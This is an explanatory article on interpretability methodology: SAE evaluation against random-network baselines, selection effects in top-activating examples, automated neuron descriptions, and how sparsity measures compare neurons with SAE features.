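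The score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. On a billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard ones, but their interpretability scores were similar.

#### Why a random network has describable features

One feature in an untrained Pythia model was active on the word "trainers". Its strongest examples included trainers at a tennis club, medical "task trainers" and Asics running shoes. A description that named the word would be correct and would predict the feature's activity very well. But it would not be evidence that the network had learned a concept, because the feature is active whether the word means coaches or shoes.

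Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of how such features survive. Suppose the input x is already a sparse combination of meaningful directions:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z lists their strengths, most of which are close to zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay the same, so an SAE can still look for them. Real layers also do more than multiply by a matrix. In small experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network made the data easier to reconstruct sparsely, even when they were only random noise. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

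#### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature spread its activity over different words. If p is the share of a feature's activity that falls on a given word, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way, so their features remained tied to one or a few words.

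High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the noise control had high entropy everywhere. Entropy is more informative when combined with the interpretability score. In the randomised versions of the largest model, features that responded to more words had worse descriptions. The trained version had some features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well, but averaging over all the features in a sample hides them.

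### Replies from SAE researchers

According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers replied on Twitter that they accepted the results but thought the automated interpretability procedure partly explained them.

Karvonen and Marks are also among the researchers behind a set of SAE tests that includes a comparison of this kind. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained SAEs on one layer of the billion-parameter Pythia model, before and after the model's training. They then compared the two groups on several measures:

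| Measure | Which SAEs did better |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Those on the trained model, slightly |
| Sparse probing: predicting a labelled concept from a few features | Those on the trained model, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal: removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier by ablating features | Those on the trained model, clearly |
| Targeted probe perturbation: disrupting one classifier without harming the others | Those on the untrained model |

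The two measures on which the trained model clearly leads both use human labels. A label such as a person's profession doesn't depend on a single word, so features tied to single words are less useful for predicting it.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that probes on raw activations, rather than SAE features, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. The 10-point gap shows that training made the labelled concepts easier to read from the activations, which gives any SAE on the trained model a better starting point. The gap doesn't show that the SAE divided the activations into the right features. The SAEs on the untrained model did about as well as probes on its raw activations, or worse.

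Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a difference in scoring may partly explain why their interpretability scores were slightly higher for the trained model. Their judge decided which passages would activate a feature, while Heap and colleagues mainly had a judge check which words had been marked correctly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also had a judge assess passages and got similar results for trained and random models.

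In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin later tested how much each of the benchmark's scores changes when it is rerun on the same SAE, and whether it tracks the truth on synthetic data. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed more than one check at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using either. Sparse probing is therefore the better evidence for a difference. The reversed result in the last row is also less troubling, especially since Karvonen and colleagues had already warned against comparing that score across models.

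### Known features that SAEs fail to find

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check an SAE against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs favorable settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 features to learn and a target of 20 active at a time.

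They scored the SAEs in two ways. *Explained variance* measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

*Explained variance* is 1 for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs its input perfectly and 0 for one that always outputs the mean. *Recovery* is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary.

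The team tested four SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns thresholds, and Matryoshka arranges its features in a hierarchy.

When all true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

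In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The low figures in the second version depend on counting every feature equally. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 60% of all feature activity. An SAE that finds those features captures much of the activity in a typical input, although it would be poor at finding a rare and dangerous concept. This defence of SAEs doesn't apply to the first version, where all features were equally common and three designs still reconstructed two thirds of the variance from mostly wrong directions.

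Features also occur independently in these data, unlike in language. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on another synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered them best. Its advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK SAEs stayed competitive with fully trained ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE feature has a direction, stored in the part of the SAE called the *decoder*, and a rule for when it is active, stored in the *encoder*. For their tests on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three SAEs that could learn only some of this:

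- The *Frozen Decoder* has random directions that never change, but it learns the rules.
- The *Frozen Encoder* has random rules, apart from learned thresholds, and learns the directions.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* learns the rules and can adjust each direction, as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

Korznikov and colleagues call these baselines. They are also partial null models, each with one kind of learning removed or restricted. The main comparison used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and SAEs with 73,728 features. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features:

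| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the causal editing test, researchers copy feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". They try to make the model output "Japan" as the country Paris is in, but still output "French" as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

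Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but 0.55 on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. The researchers don't attribute the 0.87 to a particular baseline, but they report an interpretability score of 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

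Choosing the best baseline for each measure is fair if the claim is about the measures, because a high score from even one partly random system casts doubt on that measure. But a reader of the abstract could easily think that a single random SAE matched a trained one on every measure, and none did in the experiments.

#### Which part each score depends on

Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, not on its direction, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn most of what they measure. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant null model for these scores, and it does worse. It scores 0.638 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.50, so its lead over guessing is a little over 60% of the trained SAE's. On interpretability, only about 30% of its features score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averages 0.90.

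A 60% lead from random rules is still large, partly because the test picks the feature most closely related to each concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because the limit on its directions leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

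Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary concept's direction has practically no chance of falling within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. This rules out a close match but not a partial one. Their experiment with tighter limits answers the objection better. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can lean towards a concept with a cosine of only about 0.31, yet the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The editing score fell to about 0.55 when the directions were completely frozen, so the remaining freedom seems to matter for that score.

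#### How close the scores were

"Match" overstates how close some of these results are. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and tested whether the fully trained version was better than each frozen one, across two language models and several settings. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs each, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the SAEs were equally good.

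On Meta's Llama-3-8B, the causal editing test barely distinguished a working SAE from a failed one. A Frozen Decoder SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 50%, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The near-tie is therefore very weak evidence about random directions.

### When trained and random systems tie

A score supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds,

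odds after = odds before × P(score if features are learned) / P(score if they are not)

If a trained and a random system are equally likely to score 0.9, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The score is then no evidence for or against the features being learned. Other evidence for a feature, such as a successful intervention on the model, is unaffected.

Korznikov and colleagues accept this limit and present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs. Heap and colleagues similarly changed the title of their paper, which first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, to one about the metrics. They say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

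The features of a random network can be meaningful too. If an SAE finds a "trainers" feature there, that feature is present in the activations, but it comes from the text. The commenter who summarised the researchers' replies was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

How well a random network does also depends on how much of the meaning is already in its input. Heap and colleagues point to earlier research on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Their explanation is that each word in a text is rare and already has a meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or correspond to any one part of the input. A random network can pass on the word "trainers", but a network has to compute that a knight is attacking two pieces at once.

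## Which neurons, features and examples are shown

The "trainers" feature in an untrained network looks convincing if we see only the passages that activate it most strongly, because they all contain the word. Researchers who present such examples choose the unit (a neuron, a feature or another direction), the inputs to show for it, and the dataset those inputs come from. A careless choice of any one of these can mislead readers, even if the others are chosen carefully. For example, a study can pick neurons at random but show only the strongest passages for each, or it can show a fair range of passages but only for the one neuron that turned out to be easy to interpret.

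### Top-activating examples

Most displays use *top-activating examples*. Researchers run a large collection of text or images through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and show the top ten or twenty. There are good reasons for this. If a neuron is active on one passage in a hundred, about four in five random samples of 20 passages won't contain any that activate it. Strong activations also tend to have larger effects on the network's output, so interpreting them correctly matters more.

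The inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly can be much more alike than the rest. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input seem to respond to only one if you look just at their top examples. Even one of their clearest SAE features, which responds to Arabic script, is less specific at low activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the label is a good one. But that share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active.

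In an invented case, a neuron fires on 1,000 passages. The 20 strongest are all about sailing, but only 15% of the other 980 are, which is 147 passages. Suppose the top 20 are spread between activations of 7 and 10 and average 8.5, while the rest lie below 7 and average 1, whatever their topic. The share of sailing passages then depends on the sampling rule:

| Passages sampled | Share about sailing |
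|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 100% |
| Two from each of ten equal intervals of activation | 40.5% |
| All 1,000, weighted by activation | 28% |
| 20 at random from the 1,000 | 16.7% on average |

All four figures are correct. The top one supports the claim that the text is about sailing when this neuron is very active. It doesn't support calling the neuron a sailing detector, since the neuron fires on something else five times out of six. A random sample has a drawback too, because someone who saw three or four sailing passages among 20 might miss a real pattern at the top of the range.

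### One neuron, four datasets

Changing the dataset can completely change what a neuron appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets and examined the final layer's vector for each sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 numbers a neuron, although in language models the word usually means a hidden MLP unit.

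The top sentences for neuron 221 looked like this in three of the datasets:

- Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs.
- Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event.
- Among sentences from novels, they had characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

Someone who had used only one dataset would have had a plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

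To find out how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
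| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

People evidently don't see a pattern in just any ten sentences. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

The team argues that the patterns differ between datasets partly because the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, so the sentences furthest along a direction are of a different kind in each. The team attributes the appearance of any pattern at all to local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other, even if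 the direction itself has no meaning. Distance measurements supported this, as top sentences were more like close neighbours in sets where annotators had found a pattern than in sets where they had not.

Some patterns probably came from the annotators, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. A few odd sentences also recurred, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

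Some of BERT's directions do have a stable meaning. The team checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given neuron's axis. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, though chance alone would produce practically none.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling them into one corpus isn't enough, because a single source could still supply all the top examples. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used a mixed corpus and counted the sources behind each set of top prompts. All 50 sets drew on at least two of the component datasets, and 36 drew on four or more. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only maximal activations,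 so this check addresses only the choice of dataset, not the choice of inputs within it.

### How a description gets its score

Nobody can read examples for every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL and score its own descriptions. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

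1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and find the five with the neuron's strongest activations.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation of each token, and have it write a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, only the description, and have it predict the activation of each token in excerpts that were not used to write it.
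4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a.

In symbols, with s̄ and ā for the averages,

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are no help. It substitutes for a more direct test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the gold standard was to replace the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measure how well this preserved the model's output. That took too many resources to do routinely.

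The score depends heavily on the excerpts used in step 3. It was generally low on random excerpts. Bills and colleagues also reported a higher *top-and-random* score, which combines random excerpts with some of those that activate the neuron most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for the mixture. Most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample may contain too little activity to test a description. A neuron with several functions may also have no simple description, but it is still useful to know whether the method would work on a neuron with one function.

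The sailing neuron shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the 1,000 passages that activate it come from a corpus of 100,000, of which 400 are about sailing, and that 167 of those 400 activate the neuron. The description is "sailing", and for simplicity the simulator predicts only whether the neuron fires on a passage. Over the whole corpus, the correlation between prediction and truth is 0.26. If we instead test the description on five of the top 20 passages and five random ones, the simulator is right about the five top passages. It is wrong about a random passage only if the passage is about sailing but doesn't activate the neuron (233 passages) or activates it but isn't about sailing (833). These make up about 1% of the corpus, so about 95% of the time the simulator is right about all five random passages too, and the description gets a perfect score of 1.

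Real top-and-random scores were mostly poor even with this advantage. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average of 0.15 for the whole model and notes that the descriptions tended to be too broad. OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and that by GPT-4's assessment these account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". That wording is accurate, but people repeating the claim can easily leave out "top-activating".

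The choice of neurons can also raise a study's average score. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of presenting excerpts to the model that writes the descriptions. With the original format and GPT-4, randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.121, while neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the earlier study averaged 0.228. The original format ranked first on the preselected neurons but not on the random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the selection, which favoured the original format because the neurons had been chosen for scoring well with it. The ranking mattered little here, since the differences between formats were small with GPT-4.

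### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else, and measured two kinds of error:

precision = share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron

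recall = share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. F1, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when they paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions were much better than random pairings, but wrong far more often than a reader would expect from a score of 0.8. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

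These descriptions could score well on the original test for the same reason as "sailing" did. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Half the description is wrong, but the test will reveal the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001".

Their own test counts any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict standard for descriptions written from the strongest examples. Some of the inputs that lowered recall may have activated the neuron only weakly. But a higher threshold would push precision below 0.64, because even fewer of the described inputs would count as activating the neuron.

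Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way their descriptions suggest. In their example, the model is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is". A researcher replaces the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation on "The year after 2000 is", and if the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. The tasks they tested were converting units, comparing numbers, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most of them, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the method could find neurons that affected the model's answers, but the descriptions seldom identified them.

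### Weak activations and near misses

Newer scoring methods sample more of a unit's activation range. Bricken and colleagues divided the range of each feature and neuron into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers rated 412 intervals without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. For automated scoring, half of the 60 short passages came from across the intervals. The researchers found that stronger activations fitted the interpretation of a feature better than weaker ones, which they could not have seen from top examples alone.

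The research group EleutherAI draws five examples from each tenth of a feature's activating examples and adds twenty random passages on which the feature is inactive. A language model then judges which passages activate the feature, or whether someone has marked the right words in them. Since each tenth contains equally many examples, weak activations count for more than they would if the activation range were split into equal intervals. For the sailing neuron, the share of sailing passages would be 16.7% under this rule and 40.5% with equal intervals, so researchers who report only that they sampled the full range leave out a choice that affects the result. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to human evaluation. They criticise studies that have crowd workers check only the top inputs, and they measure the correlation over a wider range.

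Random inactive passages are easy to reject, however. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages would rarely expose the mistake because few contain "stop". A *hard negative*, a passage that looks as though it should activate the unit but doesn't, would expose it. In this case, that could be a passage about a bus stop. Huang and colleagues' word lists can turn up such cases because every item fits the description. Bills and colleagues also had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and then revise its descriptions after seeing the neuron's actual activations, which raised the descriptions' scores.

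Other researchers no longer try to find a single description for each neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which studies image models, describes a neuron as a combination of concepts and finds roles that someone looking only at the images that activate it most would miss. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a language-model neuron's activity into several patterns and reports higher correlations than methods that write a description in one pass. To interpret such a result, readers still need to know which passages were used to calculate the correlation.

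### The car-and-dog circuit

One of the most influential examples in the field was a circuit, a small set of connected components, in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and there is no pure car neuron. They interpreted this as the network saving neurons, because a later layer can still tell which is present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They called this superposition, and the circuit became standard evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

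The essay presented its examples as illustrations and called its main claims speculative. But it also listed superposition among the patterns the team had seen "over and over" in its circuits, and the car detector was its only example. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Olah, wrote that it was the only example they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure, and no longer accepts the original interpretation of this one. In Cammarata's new interpretation, no later neuron recovers the car signal from the combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there.

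The number of examples and the interpretation are separate problems. The circuit would prove that superposition can happen in a real image model if the original interpretation were right, but not if Cammarata's is. Even under the original interpretation, one circuit couldn't show that superposition is common. A second or third circuit would have helped with both problems, because researchers could have checked whether the same explanation fitted each one.

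Cammarata's recollection doesn't establish what the other researchers saw, and some evidence for superposition doesn't depend on this circuit. Bricken and colleagues point to experiments in which small networks developed superposition during training. *Zoom In* also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, an observation about the neuron's inputs that doesn't depend on where the car signal goes next. Cammarata's alternative, that most neurons in a modern language model have one main function, needs evidence from many neurons.

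### Existence and frequency

Olah and colleagues defend chosen examples by comparing their work to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells were qualitative and showed whatever he put under the lens, but they still changed biology. The comparison is fair for discovery, since nobody could have measured how common cells were before someone had noticed one. Researchers trying to understand a new kind of unit also have good reason to begin with the clearest example.

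Researchers can also study a chosen example more closely than a random sample. For curve detectors in InceptionV1, one team checked images that activated the neurons strongly and moderately, made artificial curves at many angles, traced the connections in and out, and set the weights of replacement neurons by hand. They concede that these tests can't exclude rare cases in which the neurons respond to something else, but the tests are far stronger evidence about these neurons than a page of top images.

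Hand-picked examples can't show how common something is, even when the researcher admits to picking them. Bricken and colleagues handle this well by calling the features they study in detail, including the Arabic one, "cherry-picked" and presenting that part of the paper as an existence proof. They cover the typical feature in a separate part, and they published every feature in a browser that can sort them at random. Their analysis of the typical feature still involved a choice, since they first set aside 168 features that were never active and 292 that were almost never active, together 11% of the 4,096. OpenAI likewise released descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with top-activating passages, random samples from several activation levels and a completely random sample. Huang and colleagues could audit the descriptions because these data were public.

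Suppose a paper prints 20 features from a dictionary of 4,096, and all 20 are clear. The page could look the same whether the researchers chose the features or drew them at random, but the two methods support different conclusions. If the researchers chose them, the reader can conclude that at least 20 features, or 0.5% of the dictionary, are clear. If they drew them at random, the reader can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the dictionary is clear.

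## Neurons or learned features: how the measure decides which looks sparse

In 2026 several teams challenged the view that neurons are too tangled to study and that SAE features are the better unit. Both sides call their preferred unit *sparse* and have figures to support it. But they often measure different things, so neurons that look far from sparse by one measure can look sparse by another.

### Four measures of sparsity

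A description of a network's activations is *dense* if it takes many units to describe a single input, and *sparse* if it takes only a few. Researchers put a number on this in at least four ways:

- The *number of active units* is how many neurons or features are on for a typical input. SAE researchers call it L0.
- The *share of active units* is that number divided by the number of units available.
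- The *number of units needed to preserve a behaviour* is how many must keep their values for the model to go on doing something, such as choosing the right verb form.
- *Concepts per unit* is how many unrelated things one unit stands for. A unit with one is *monosemantic* and a unit with several is *polysemantic*.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a team has trained an SAE with 20,000 features on it. These are invented results:

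| Measure | Neurons | SAE features | Which looks sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on a typical word | 150 | 200 | Neurons |
| Share active | 15% | 1% | SAE features |
| Needed to keep 90% of a behaviour | 30 | 45 | Neurons |
| Concepts per unit | 3 | 1.2 | SAE features |

A team could report any one row and call its unit the sparser one. The share of units active at a time is the easiest measure to change. Doubling an SAE's size to 40,000 features while keeping 200 active at a time halves the share, but describing a word still takes as many features as before.

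Measuring how often a neuron is active also requires a definition of "active". In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Most current language models use a smoother function that almost never gives exactly zero, so researchers must choose a threshold. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about the language model Gemma-2-2B, reports neurons that were above its threshold 10% to 25% of the time, which is fairly dense. In the same experiments, small sets of neurons were enough to control what the model did. The post's author is less sure how far this holds for other tasks and models.

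Sparse units are not necessarily cleanly interpretable either. Bricken and colleagues show this with a network that has a single on-off neuron. The input is A, B, C or D with equal probability, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B, even though at most one neuron is ever active. Bricken and colleagues also trained real models with only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

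SAEs have a version of this problem. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, but we would learn nothing from it. It would only need a separate feature for every activation vector. Training an SAE to use few active features can also damage the features it learns. A feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because some other feature already covers those words.

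### The ratings behind the earlier view

Most of the early evidence against neurons concerned how many concepts each unit represents. In the blind rating by Bricken and colleagues, units scored from 0 to 14, with higher scores for a confident, specific explanation that fitted both a unit's inputs and its effect on the output. They regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median SAE feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

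The gap is so large that bias in a single rater is unlikely to explain all of it, although the ratings covered only 162 features and neurons. Features also did better in an automated test, in which a language model had to pick out the words a unit made more likely from real and random candidates. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The more serious limitation is that the model being studied had only one layer and 512 neurons. A network that small may have to share its neurons between concepts in a way that a large one does not.

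OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL in the same year seemed to confirm the result in a larger model. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most lenient measure. The project also searched for better directions. It started from a random direction, wrote a description of it, adjusted the direction to fit the description, and repeated the last two steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in one layer had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The gap is somewhat inflated because the search adjusted the directions, but not the neurons, to raise this score.

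*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared neurons with SAE features on a much larger scale and also found the SAE features much more interpretable. Neurons were still harder to describe when only the most active ones were counted, so the gap was not due only to many neurons being weakly active at once.

None of this measured how many neurons a behaviour needs. Studies of circuits did, and they seemed to favour SAEs too.

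### Before and after the output projection

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced much of the SAEs' advantage in those studies to where researchers had measured the neurons. An MLP layer first computes the activations of its hidden neurons. Its *output projection* then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds up the results. The model adds this sum to the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and writes to.

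Take a layer with four neurons, of which only the second is active, with an activation of 5. If its fixed vector is (0.2, −0.4, 0.6), we get

activations: (0, 5, 0, 0)  MLP output: (1, −2, 3)

One of the four numbers is non-zero before the projection, and all three numbers after it are non-zero, even though the layer has done only one thing. Earlier circuit studies used the numbers after the projection as "neurons" when comparing them with SAE features.

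Arora and colleagues argue that the hidden activations are the natural choice because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, which gives each one its own role. The individual numbers of the MLP output have no such role and are not neurons in the usual sense. This correction does not affect the 2023 ratings, because Bricken and colleagues had used hidden activations.

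#### How the experiment worked

The task was subject–verb agreement. A prompt such as "The parents" should lead to "are", and its counterpart "The parent" to "is". Harder prompts put another noun in the way, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The score m was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, measured as the difference between their logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and proceeded as follows:

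1. On 300 pairs of prompts, estimate how much each unit contributes to m.
2. Keep the k units with the highest estimates. These form the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, ablate all the other units and measure how much of m is left.
4. Repeat for different values of k and different kinds of unit.

With hidden activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. SAE features still did somewhat better.

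Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing the first step. The usual estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the slope, which is how much m changes per unit of activation. The slope varies between the two activations, so a common method, *integrated gradients*, averages it over several points, here ten. Arora and colleagues switched to *RelP*, which calculates the slope once, in a copy of the model whose nonlinear parts are frozen at their values for that prompt. They used the frozen copy only to choose the units and tested the circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons then preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE ones.

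Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is less than 0.05% of them. There may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because the study counts the same neuron at two places in a sentence as two units.

Someone who prefers SAEs might object that RelP suits neurons. RelP also improved the results for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but it helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. The objection does not weaken the finding that a small neuron circuit exists, because a circuit that passes the test on the original model is valid however researchers found it. The objection matters more for the tie, since a better search might also shrink the SAE circuits.

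Another choice favoured the SAEs. An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and the part it misses is its *error term*. Arora and colleagues followed earlier practice and allowed a circuit to include the error term as a unit. This barely raises the number of units in the circuit, but it adds a whole vector of activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

#### Few neurons, many connections

A circuit also includes the connections between its units. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, their best method preserved over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 connections. So a behaviour that depends on few neurons can still involve a very large number of connections. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons alone in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

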